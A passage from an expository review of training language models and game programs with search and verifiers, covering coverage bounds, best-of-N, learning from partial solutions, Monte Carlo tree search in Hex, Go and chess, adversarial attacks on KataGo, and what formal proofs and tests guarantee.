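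$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the number of samples it takes on average to see $y^*$ once. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If $y^*$ has a probability of one half on half of the prompts and one in a hundred on the rest, the coefficient is $(2 + 100)/2 = 51$, nearly all of it due to the harder half.

The goal is a model that gives $y^*$ more than half of its probability on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. Past one half, picking the most likely word at each step is certain to produce $y^*$. Huang and colleagues consider every method that learns about the starting policy only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities. They prove that, for some families $\Pi$ of models, any such method needs a total number of samples $m$ of at least

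$$m \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1 + \log (C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon))},$$

up to a constant factor. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the family, and its logarithm reflects how much there is to learn.

Fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs comes close to this limit. To leave at most a probability $\delta$ on other answers, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log |\Pi| \,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

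samples, leaving out a term for the small chance that training fails. For a fixed $\delta$ this matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors. Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles the cost, and halving the share of failed prompts quadruples it. A variant that stops early on easy prompts and keeps sampling on hard ones reduces $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$. The guarantee assumes that some model in the family can represent the best-of-N distribution exactly, which real training does not ensure.

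Active exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. The learner updates its policy as it samples, rather than drawing every answer from the starting policy, and gets a bonus for trying answers unlike those it has seen. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each answer has $d$ known features and a weighted sum of them determines its probability. The best answer's probability can be exponentially small in $d$, so best-of-N needs exponentially many samples. An explorer can learn the $d$ weights from the scores of mediocre answers and work out which answer is best, using only polynomially many samples.

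The example is very simple, and the result requires the best answer to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. It also depends on graded scores, because an explorer can't learn any weights from a proof checker that rejects every attempt. Tree search, which builds an answer step by step, is another way to go beyond independent samples, and it also benefits from scores for partial answers.

Coverage still matters when an imperfect reward model scores an unlimited supply of samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the chosen answer falls short of a good comparison policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs, and $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy. With $C = 100$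 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the shortfall in such cases is at least 0.25, however many samples the developer draws. This can happen because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about the rare outputs that matter most.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, supplies most of the coverage. Developers usually judge it by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually follows. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure for a model that will later go through search. Whether best-of-N works depends on how often the model makes a good answer more than $N$ times less likely than the training distribution does. That depends on the tail of the distribution, which an average such as cross-entropy can hide. In their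 experiment with a reasoning task on graphs, cross-entropy kept improving during training while coverage at times got worse, so the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy was not the best starting point for search. The task was small and artificial, and nobody can calculate their coverage measure directly for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Measured coverage and how to spend a budget

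Brown and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models often have better coverage than their first attempts suggest. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56 per cent. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43 per cent. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000.

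The mathematics figures probably overstate what the models could do, because the check covered only the final answer. The tiny model Pythia-160M got 0.27 per cent of these problems right with one sample and 57 per cent with 10,000. Many answers are small whole numbers, so some of those successes must be lucky guesses, and the reasoning behind them is bad training data. On the programming-contest problems, where luck helps much less, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

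More recent measurements also find many problems that a model fails to solve even in hundreds of attempts. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) used a model with 7 billion parameters to generate 512 solutions to each of 60 problems from the HMMT, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. Only 27 of the problems had any correct answer among the 512.

Their main subject is how to divide a budget when the final check is expensive, as with a long test suite. A cheap reward model scores every sample, and the developer decides which ones to check. If the developer knew how likely each score was to pass, the best rule would be a threshold: check a sample if its chance of passing exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise discard it and draw another. The threshold solves

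$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R) - \tau,\, 0)\big] = \tau\, c_{\text{gen}},$$

where $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of drawing and scoring a sample, $c_{\text{ver}}$ the cost of a check, and $h(R)$ the chance that a sample with score $R$ passes. The expected cost of finding a correct output is then $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$.

Suppose generating a sample takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One sample in ten gets a high score, and half of these pass the check. Of the rest, 1 per cent pass. The equation gives $\tau = 0.25$, so the developer should check only the high scorers. This takes an average of 40 units per correct output, compared with about 186 if every sample is checked.

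In practice the developer knows neither the distribution of scores nor $h$. Dughmi and colleagues' procedure starts with a small batch and checks its highest-scoring samples. If none passes, it draws more, keeps the unchecked ones in the pool and roughly doubles the budget. If a higher-scoring sample is never less likely to pass than a lower-scoring one, the procedure's expected total budget is at most 154 times that of the ideal rule, a very loose guarantee. In the experiments, where each check counted as much as ten samples, it used a budget 2.9 times smaller on the mathematics problems than the smallest fixed division that always succeeded, and 5.5 times smaller on a set of programming problems. It used less because problems differ in difficulty, and a fixed division has to be large enough for the hardest one.

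These results include only the problems with at least one correct sample. The procedure would have kept doubling its budget on the other 33 HMMT problems. A developer collecting training data can set a limit and skip such problems, but then the model never learns from them.

### When almost no attempt succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, all eight attempts in a batch almost always fail. There is then no successful output to fine-tune on, and GRPO gives the problem no weight because all eight rewards equal their average. Sampling the hardest problems therefore uses compute but rarely improves the model, which learns mostly from problems it could already partly solve.

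The simplest remedy is to mix in easier problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that this worked on a task where the other methods tested solved no test problems. The easier problems presumably must require the same skills as the hard ones. If practice on them raises $p$ on a hard problem from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a batch of 64 will contain a good output almost half the time.

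Another remedy is to give the model part of a solution and let it finish. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will produce a complete solution about once in a million attempts, but if it is given the first nineteen steps, it will succeed half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can be given only the first eighteen, and again only one step is uncertain. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, prove that in the worst case ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially many samples in the length of the solution, while learning from partial solutions needs only polynomially many.

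Researchers tested the method on 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length, which gave them 3,000 partly solved problems, and trained the model on these and the 1,000 originals with reinforcement learning. The model trained only on its own continuations, not on the part of the solution it was given.

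The strongest alternative was to fine-tune on the same correct solutions and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. For the same compute, using partial solutions gave more than three times the accuracy on the original problems, a difference of over 45 percentage points. It also reached any given accuracy with about half the compute, even counting the search for the first solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition not used in training, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent.

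On the problems examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the part of the solution given to the model included one key idea, such as the right lemma, and then jumped. In one case, more than half of the partial solutions referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but during training the model gradually replaced it with another theorem that it had used less than 2 per cent of the time, so it was not just memorising the idea it was given. Training only on partly solved problems also improved the model's performance on the original problems, which the theory does not explain.

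This method still needs one correct solution to each problem, which takes $1/p$ samples on average, but it doesn't need to find one again in every round. The solution can also come from elsewhere. Solutions from a Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama model as its own did. If nobody has solved a problem, the method can't be used on it because there is no solution to cut.

A fixed cut becomes too easy as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts the length of the given part throughout training so that about half of the attempts succeed. If $p$ is the success rate, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the model learns most from comparing successes with failures at roughly this rate. The given part shrinks to nothing towards the end of training. With the same training compute, a 1.7-billion-parameter model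 trained this way solved 48.2 per cent of new hard problems unaided, compared with 36.2 per cent for fixed cuts and 30.1 per cent for ordinary GRPO. It also solved about 17 per cent of the problems on which all 16 attempts had failed before training.

The method had outside help, because those reference solutions came from DeepSeek's much stronger R1. Its compute budget also excludes a preliminary measurement of how hard each problem was. The advantage over GRPO fell from 22 percentage points in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 9 in one with 4 billion, so a leading model may gain less, at least on problems of this difficulty.

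*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives help more sparingly. It reveals the first part of a solution only when every unaided attempt has failed, and accepts an aided answer only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses partial solutions to generate answers, but trains the model as if it had seen only the original problem and corrects for the difference, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on help it won't have later. None of these methods works if the model can't finish a solution even when given most of it.

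## Tree search as the teacher in Hex, Go and chess

Tree search in a board game uses the lines of play it has already examined to choose which one to examine next, whereas best-of-N draws its candidates independently. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game, so the final result is always scored correctly. Under these conditions, programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play by learning to imitate their own search.

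### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Older chess programs looked ahead by trying every move. Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat dates to 2006, instead samples lines of play and skips some moves by design. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, it stores the number of visits $n(s,a)$ and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the simulations that passed through that move.

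In AlphaGo Zero and its successors, a neural network guides the search. Given a position, it outputs a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ and a value $v(s)$, which predicts who will win. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the most promising move in each position until it leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree, along with the policy's probabilities for the moves available there.
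3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position. Earlier programs played random moves to the end of the game instead and recorded who won.
4. Backing up: the search adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new value in each move's average, from the point of view of the player who made the move.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, write AlphaZero's selection rule as

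$$\arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1+n(s,a)} \,\right],$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy likes or the search has rarely visited. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows while the search visits other moves.

After the simulations, the moves' shares of the visits at the root form an improved policy. Training adjusts the network to predict these shares, and the updated network guides the next search.

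The growing bonus lets the search find moves that the policy rarely plays. Suppose a position has two moves. The policy plays A 95 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent, but A wins 40 per cent of games and B wins 80 per cent. Let $c = 1$, count an unvisited move's value as 0, and assume that every evaluation is exact. The first 99 simulations all go to A. By then B's bonus has reached $0.05 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 0.497$, just above A's total of 0.495, so the hundredth simulation tries B and finds its value of 0.8. Every later simulation also goes to B, giving it 1,501 of the first 1,600 visits, so a network that imitated the search would play B 94 per cent of the time.

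The search can still overlook a move that the policy rarely plays. If the policy had played B only 0.5 per cent of the time, the search would have needed about 6,800 simulations to try it once. During training, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root so that any move has some chance of being tried.

### When the searched policy is provably no worse

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the average result of playing $a$ in position $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. If a new policy's moves have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as $\pi$'s moves in every position, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy does at least as well as $\pi$ from every position. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) notes that this guarantee requires exact values, while practical programs have only estimates.

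Even with exact values, a search with few simulations can make the policy worse. In the example with two moves, the old policy wins $0.95 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 80 = 42$ per cent of games. A search with 50 simulations never tries B, so a network that copied it would always play A and win 40 per cent. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1 that the policy plays with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy scores 0.2 on average, but a program that examines only the two most probable moves and picks the better one scores 0.

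With many simulations the problem disappears. Grill and colleagues show that the visit shares approximate the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a) - \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, y)\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}|+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of legal moves. The solution $\bar\pi$ has a high average value but pays a penalty for differing from the old policy. Keeping the old policy would cost no penalty, so the solution can't have a lower average $Q$ than the old policy has. The penalty weakens roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search can move further from the old policy. In the example, the exact solution after 1,600 simulations plays B 94.1 per cent of the time, close to the 93.8 per cent of visits that B received.

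If $\bar\pi$ stayed fixed during the search, the visit shares (with one extra visit counted for each move) would differ from it by at most $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)$ for any move. Go has 362 possible moves, so the limit is about 0.18 after 1,600 simulations. After 16 simulations it is 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. Grill and colleagues tested replacing the visit shares with the exact solution in a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game. With this change, MuZero learned the Atari game Ms Pac-Man much better with 5 simulations per move and only slightly better with 50.

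Danihelka and colleagues found a method that never makes the policy worse, however few simulations it uses, as long as the values are correct. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability. Choosing the move with the highest total is then equivalent to sampling a move from the policy. The search examines the $n$ moves with the highest totals, adds a term to each total that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. This move can differ from the one the policy would have played only if it has a higher value.

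Their training target also gives unexamined moves the position's average value under the old policy instead of zero. In the example, A's 40 per cent is below the average of 42, so the network learns to play B slightly more often even if the search never tried it. On a small 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new version learned with 2. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the new version was at least as good as MuZero.

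Both proofs assume correct values, but in practice the values come from a network that is still learning. Oren and colleagues so give less weight to uncertain estimates. They multiply each move's estimated advantage over the policy's average by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error and $\tau^2$ is the expected variance of the true advantages. If the two are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. This improved the average results of several algorithms, including the Gumbel version of AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess. The calculation assumes that the errors average to zero, so it doesn't correct for a network that consistently misjudges a certain kind of position.

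### Expert iteration in Hex

Hex is played with stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of stones, and the other the left and right edges. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. In each round of expert iteration, the training positions come from the current network's games against itself, and a tree search guided by that network works out what to play in each. The next network therefore trains on positions like those it will meet when it plays.

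They first tested the imitation step alone, with a plain tree search as the teacher. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated positions by random play. They trained one network to predict the move that the search chose in each of 100,000 positions, and another to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. The two networks had similar error rates when predicting the search's choice, 47.0 and 47.7 per cent respectively, but the one trained on visit shares played 50 Elo points better, with a margin of error of 13. A player rated $d$ Elo points above an opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game on average, so a 50-point lead gives an expected score of about 57 per cent.

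Visit shares help because they show how much the choice between moves matters. If the search splits its visits 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves, either will probably do, but training on the chosen move alone treats the other as wrong. If the split is 9,900 to 100, the second move is probably much worse. Training on visit shares therefore teaches the network to be most accurate in positions where a mistake would do the most harm.

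Training on another 300,000 positions from the network's own games added 120 Elo. The network then won 87 of 162 games (54 per cent) against the search it had learned from, so the two were about equal. The Atari network of Guo and colleagues never matched its teacher, but it also had less information about the game than its teacher did, whereas in Hex both had the whole board. Doubling the Hex teacher's simulations gave it a score of only 56 per cent against the original. Guiding its search with the trained network instead gave it 97 per cent, although this halved its speed.

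The network trained with the full loop improved faster than one trained with REINFORCE from the same starting point. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds, which is the aim of amortisation.

A version that learned from scratch, with a value network as well as a policy, played against MoHex 1.0, one of a series of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. With 10,000 search simulations each, the new program won 75.3 per cent of the games. It won 59.3 per cent when MoHex had ten times as many simulations, and 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the new program's search took. A newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo stronger on an 11×11 board but was not available to test. The games were played on a 9×9 board, and tournaments usually use larger ones.

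### AlphaGo Zero

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the same loop in Go, starting from a network that knew nothing about the game and played at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) give the details in *Nature*, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. During self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move. Training then minimised

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s) + \kappa\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

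Here $z$ is the game's result, $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The middle term makes the policy match the search's visit shares $\pi_{\text{search}}$. The last term, weighted by $\kappa$, keeps the parameters $\theta$ small to reduce overfitting.

The value term trained AlphaGo Zero's network on the result of every game it played, as determined by the rules of Go. Without those results, the policy and the value estimates could reinforce each other's mistakes, because the policy learns from a search that depends on the network's own values. Samuel's checkers program had that weakness.

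Anthony and colleagues, who developed their method independently of AlphaGo Zero, report that AlphaGo Zero used a much larger network than theirs and about 100,000 times as much computation in training. It also adopted a new network only if it beat the current one. In the Hex experiments, this test would have taken too much computation and did not seem necessary.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. After 40 days it had also overtaken the version that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Its final rating with search was 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players according to *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on the result. The network alone, choosing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055 in the *Nature* paper.

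A single pass through AlphaGo Zero's network was about as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional player, which used search and 176 graphics processors. Search still added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable at such extremes.

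The search was an excellent teacher, but AlphaGo Zero's superhuman results came from the network and the search together. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero played considerably worse without search, and suggests this is because its policy only has to be good enough for the search built on it to play well. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested MuZero on a range of tasks, including Atari and 9×9 Go, and found search most useful during training, for producing targets and data. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also treated AlphaGo Zero as a template for training on human judgement.

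### How much of the search a network can absorb

Chess provides the most direct measurements. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This gave 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years at 50 milliseconds each. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The network plays by scoring every legal move and picking the best, without looking at the opponent's replies.

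The network reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament among programs, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the training data. By the Elo formula, it would score about 8 per cent against its teacher. The same tournament included two programs that had learned from self-play, each with and without search:

| Program | Policy alone | Best move by value network | With 400 simulations |
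|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source successor to AlphaZero. Its value network, with no search beyond scoring each legal move, came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations. A newer network can therefore nearly match an older program that searches, but adding search to the newer network still gained 440 points.

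Against people in online blitz games, Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2,895, which they call grandmaster level. This rating is hard to compare with the others. The same network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on the same website, perhaps because people resign lost positions or fail to punish its occasional tactical mistakes. It also had help from Stockfish in finishing games. When its best five moves all appeared to be winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. Without this help, it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) instead calls such networks master-level, because nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

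Newer measurements still show a large gap. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows instructions about style, rates three of the DeepMind networks at about 2,400 to 2,580 against Stockfish, with the middle-sized network rated above the largest. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested one model with and without search. The model scored 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. These ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the differences within each experiment are comparable.

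A network trained to imitate a search can also improve later searches instead of replacing them. *Chessformer* (2026) describes training a 191-million-parameter network to imitate Leela Chess Zero, then using it inside Leela's own search. Versions of Leela with this network finished ahead of Stockfish in several leading computer chess tournaments.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero players of different sizes on Hex to measure how training and search can substitute for each other. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play, until there was almost no search left to remove. For example, a player that needed 1,500 simulations per move would need only about 100 after ten times the training. Search during play has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across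 all positions. The extra training therefore saves computation overall only if the network plays enough games.

Imitating a search may also be the wrong goal for a network that will play without one. For example, a search may choose a sacrifice that wins only if the player finds five precise moves afterwards. The search can find them, but a network that copies the sacrifice may not. *Beyond Search-Imitation* proposes further training by self-play without search, which rewards the network for games it wins by itself and trains it on positions from its own play.

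### Opponents that self-play never produces

All these ratings depend on the opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary only to defeat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained by self-play. They kept KataGo's network fixed, and the adversary's tree search used it to predict KataGo's replies. In the final version of the work, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

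The adversary does not play Go well, and amateurs can beat it. Its most effective strategy lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The strategy also won some games against other Go programs without further training, and a strong human player learned to use it against KataGo without a computer's help.

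KataGo's training had a perfect verifier, since the rules correctly determine who won each game, but KataGo was playing against copies of itself. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the training data contains few games that would correct the mistake. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player that always chooses rock never loses to a copy of itself, but it loses whenever its opponent chooses paper.

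Anthony and colleagues argued that tree search keeps a program from adapting too narrowly to its current opponent, because the search considers several replies to each move. This helps only if the search follows the dangerous reply far enough to reach the capture, or if the network evaluates the resulting position correctly. KataGo's network misjudged these positions. Giving KataGo more simulations made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

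Perfect play has no weakness for an opponent to exploit. In theory, self-play would reach it if the loop visited every relevant position, valued each one correctly and kept improving until no better move remained. Go has far too many positions for that, so a program can beat all its earlier versions and still have a weakness that none of them exploited.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training, another alternated between training new adversaries and training the program against them, and the third replaced the network's architecture with a transformer. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same ring strategy.

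## When checking an output is easier than producing it

The rules of Go settle who won each game, so AlphaGo Zero never learned from a wrong result. Few other tasks come with such a reliable check. When developers apply the same loop to proofs, programs or essays, they usually argue that checking an output is easier than producing it, which can mean three different things:

- Checking takes fewer computing steps. A computer can confirm that a finished timetable has no clashes faster than it can draw one up.
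- A checker is easier to learn. A network may need fewer examples to recognise a good summary than to write one.
- A particular model or person is better at checking than at producing. Many people can hear that a singer is out of tune but can't sing in tune themselves.

The training loop works only if the verifier the developer actually uses accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. This is more likely when checking an output takes fewer steps than producing it, or is easier to learn, but neither guarantees it.

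### Fewer steps: P and NP

Complexity theory measures how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomially many steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ for an input of length $n$. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomially many steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking algorithm can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems in NP, no algorithm can always find the answer in polynomially many steps, even though one can check the evidence for a "yes" that fast. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

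One candidate is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible colourings. Checking one of them takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each link. Known algorithms are much faster than trying every colouring, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of points.

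*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to step-by-step reasoning. A model has to find a chain of deductions that leads to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check that each step follows. If a solution takes ten steps, with five plausible options at each, there are nearly 10 million possible chains, but checking one chain takes only ten checks. Checking is easier only if the verifier can see the steps. If it gets just the final answer to a word problem, it may have to solve the problem again.

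The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns the worst case as inputs grow without limit, so it has no consequences for a puzzle of fixed size. Sudoku is NP-complete when the board can be any size, but a short program can solve a 4-by-4 sudoku almost instantly by trying all 288 completed grids. The conjecture also concerns the best possible algorithm, whereas a language model may fail to carry out even a simple algorithm that it can recite.

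Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object to having models check their own work. They argue that if a model mostly retrieves text similar to its training data, the number of steps in an ideal algorithm should have little effect on how well the model checks. They had GPT-4 propose and check answers to several kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring. On almost all of them, its checking made the results worse, largely because it rejected many correct answers. Using an exact checking program instead improved the results substantially.

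### Easier to learn

Some checks are quick to run but impossible to learn from examples. A computer can check a password with one comparison, but a network trained on a million rejected passwords still can't identify the right one.

Summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues suggested that a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy, and they considered whether complexity theory could explain why. Learning theory suggests that a simpler calculation takes fewer examples to learn, because the learner has fewer possible rules to choose between. But their reward model and policy could represent the same set of rules, so this argument favours the reward model only if training tends to find simple rules first, even in a large network that could represent complicated ones. There is evidence for this tendency, but researchers disagree about its cause.

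They also argue that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model because it has to choose a summary's first word before the rest exists, whereas a reward model scores the finished summary. The right probability for that first word depends on the quality of every summary that could begin with it, so learning the policy directly from examples means learning the result of a search through all those summaries.

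In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, checking was easier than producing in all three senses. A route takes few steps to check, and the model learned to judge routes it could not produce. Checking can also be easier in some of these senses but not others, as it was for GPT-4 with graph colouring.

### What different checks guarantee

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked kinds of check from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They reserve the word "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness and call the others judges. The wider sense of "verifier" includes both, but they differ greatly in what a developer can conclude when an output passes:

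| Check | What a pass guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement in every case it covers | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Game rules | The player won this game | How the player would do against other opponents |
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Learned score | Nothing certain, since the score is a prediction | Outputs unlike those in the training data |
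| Expert judgement | Nothing certain, though experts can judge qualities that nobody has written down | Mistakes that experts tend to miss |

Chen, Wang and Qu find that models have improved themselves most on tasks with the strongest checks. That fits the theory, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Mathematics and programming have strong checks, but also large collections of practice problems and many worked solutions in the pre-training data, which improve coverage.

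A guarantee can also leave out things that matter. A program can pass its tests and still be confusing or solve the wrong problem, which an expert may notice. But some tasks have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in judging them. Asking more experts would not remove an error that they all make. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy and argue that research on AI alignment includes many of them.

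### A proof for every input

In February 2026, a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in the language Lean, then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described the result in a talk and said nobody had expected it to be possible yet (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026).

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, and other programs can check it independently. A user therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. In a later talk, *Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science* (2026), de Moura gave the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a $1,000 prize problem posed by Paul Erdős and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

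The rewritten zlib had also passed its test suite, but tests cover only the inputs that someone chose to include. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, a programmer's essay, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay objects to the common conclusion that programmers should rely on informal reasoning instead, because someone who reads code carefully can also miss a bug and can't guarantee that the code works for even one input.

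A machine-checked proof establishes only the statement it proves, which may differ from what someone meant. For a compression program, a natural statement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that just copies files unchanged also satisfies this. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage.

A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. Slides for a Lean course in Hanoi, VIASM (2026), therefore recommend checking for this problem. They also recommend listing the axioms that a proof uses, since a proof with no missing steps may still rest on an extra assumption.

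A person therefore still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. This can be far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem may take three lines to state and thousands to prove. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this makes formal proofs valuable when models produce arguments that experts can no longer review unaided. The saving is less certain for software, because a complete description of what a program should do can be as hard to write as the program.

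Whoever writes a formal proof also has to include details that a human reader would fill in. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suspects that it is very large in complexity theory (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). AI models now do much of this extra writing. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a project that took 39,000 lines of Lean to verify a safety check in Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

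### Sudoku and trivia

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. That is true for a computer program and for most adults, but was not true for most of the language models that Song and colleagues tested.

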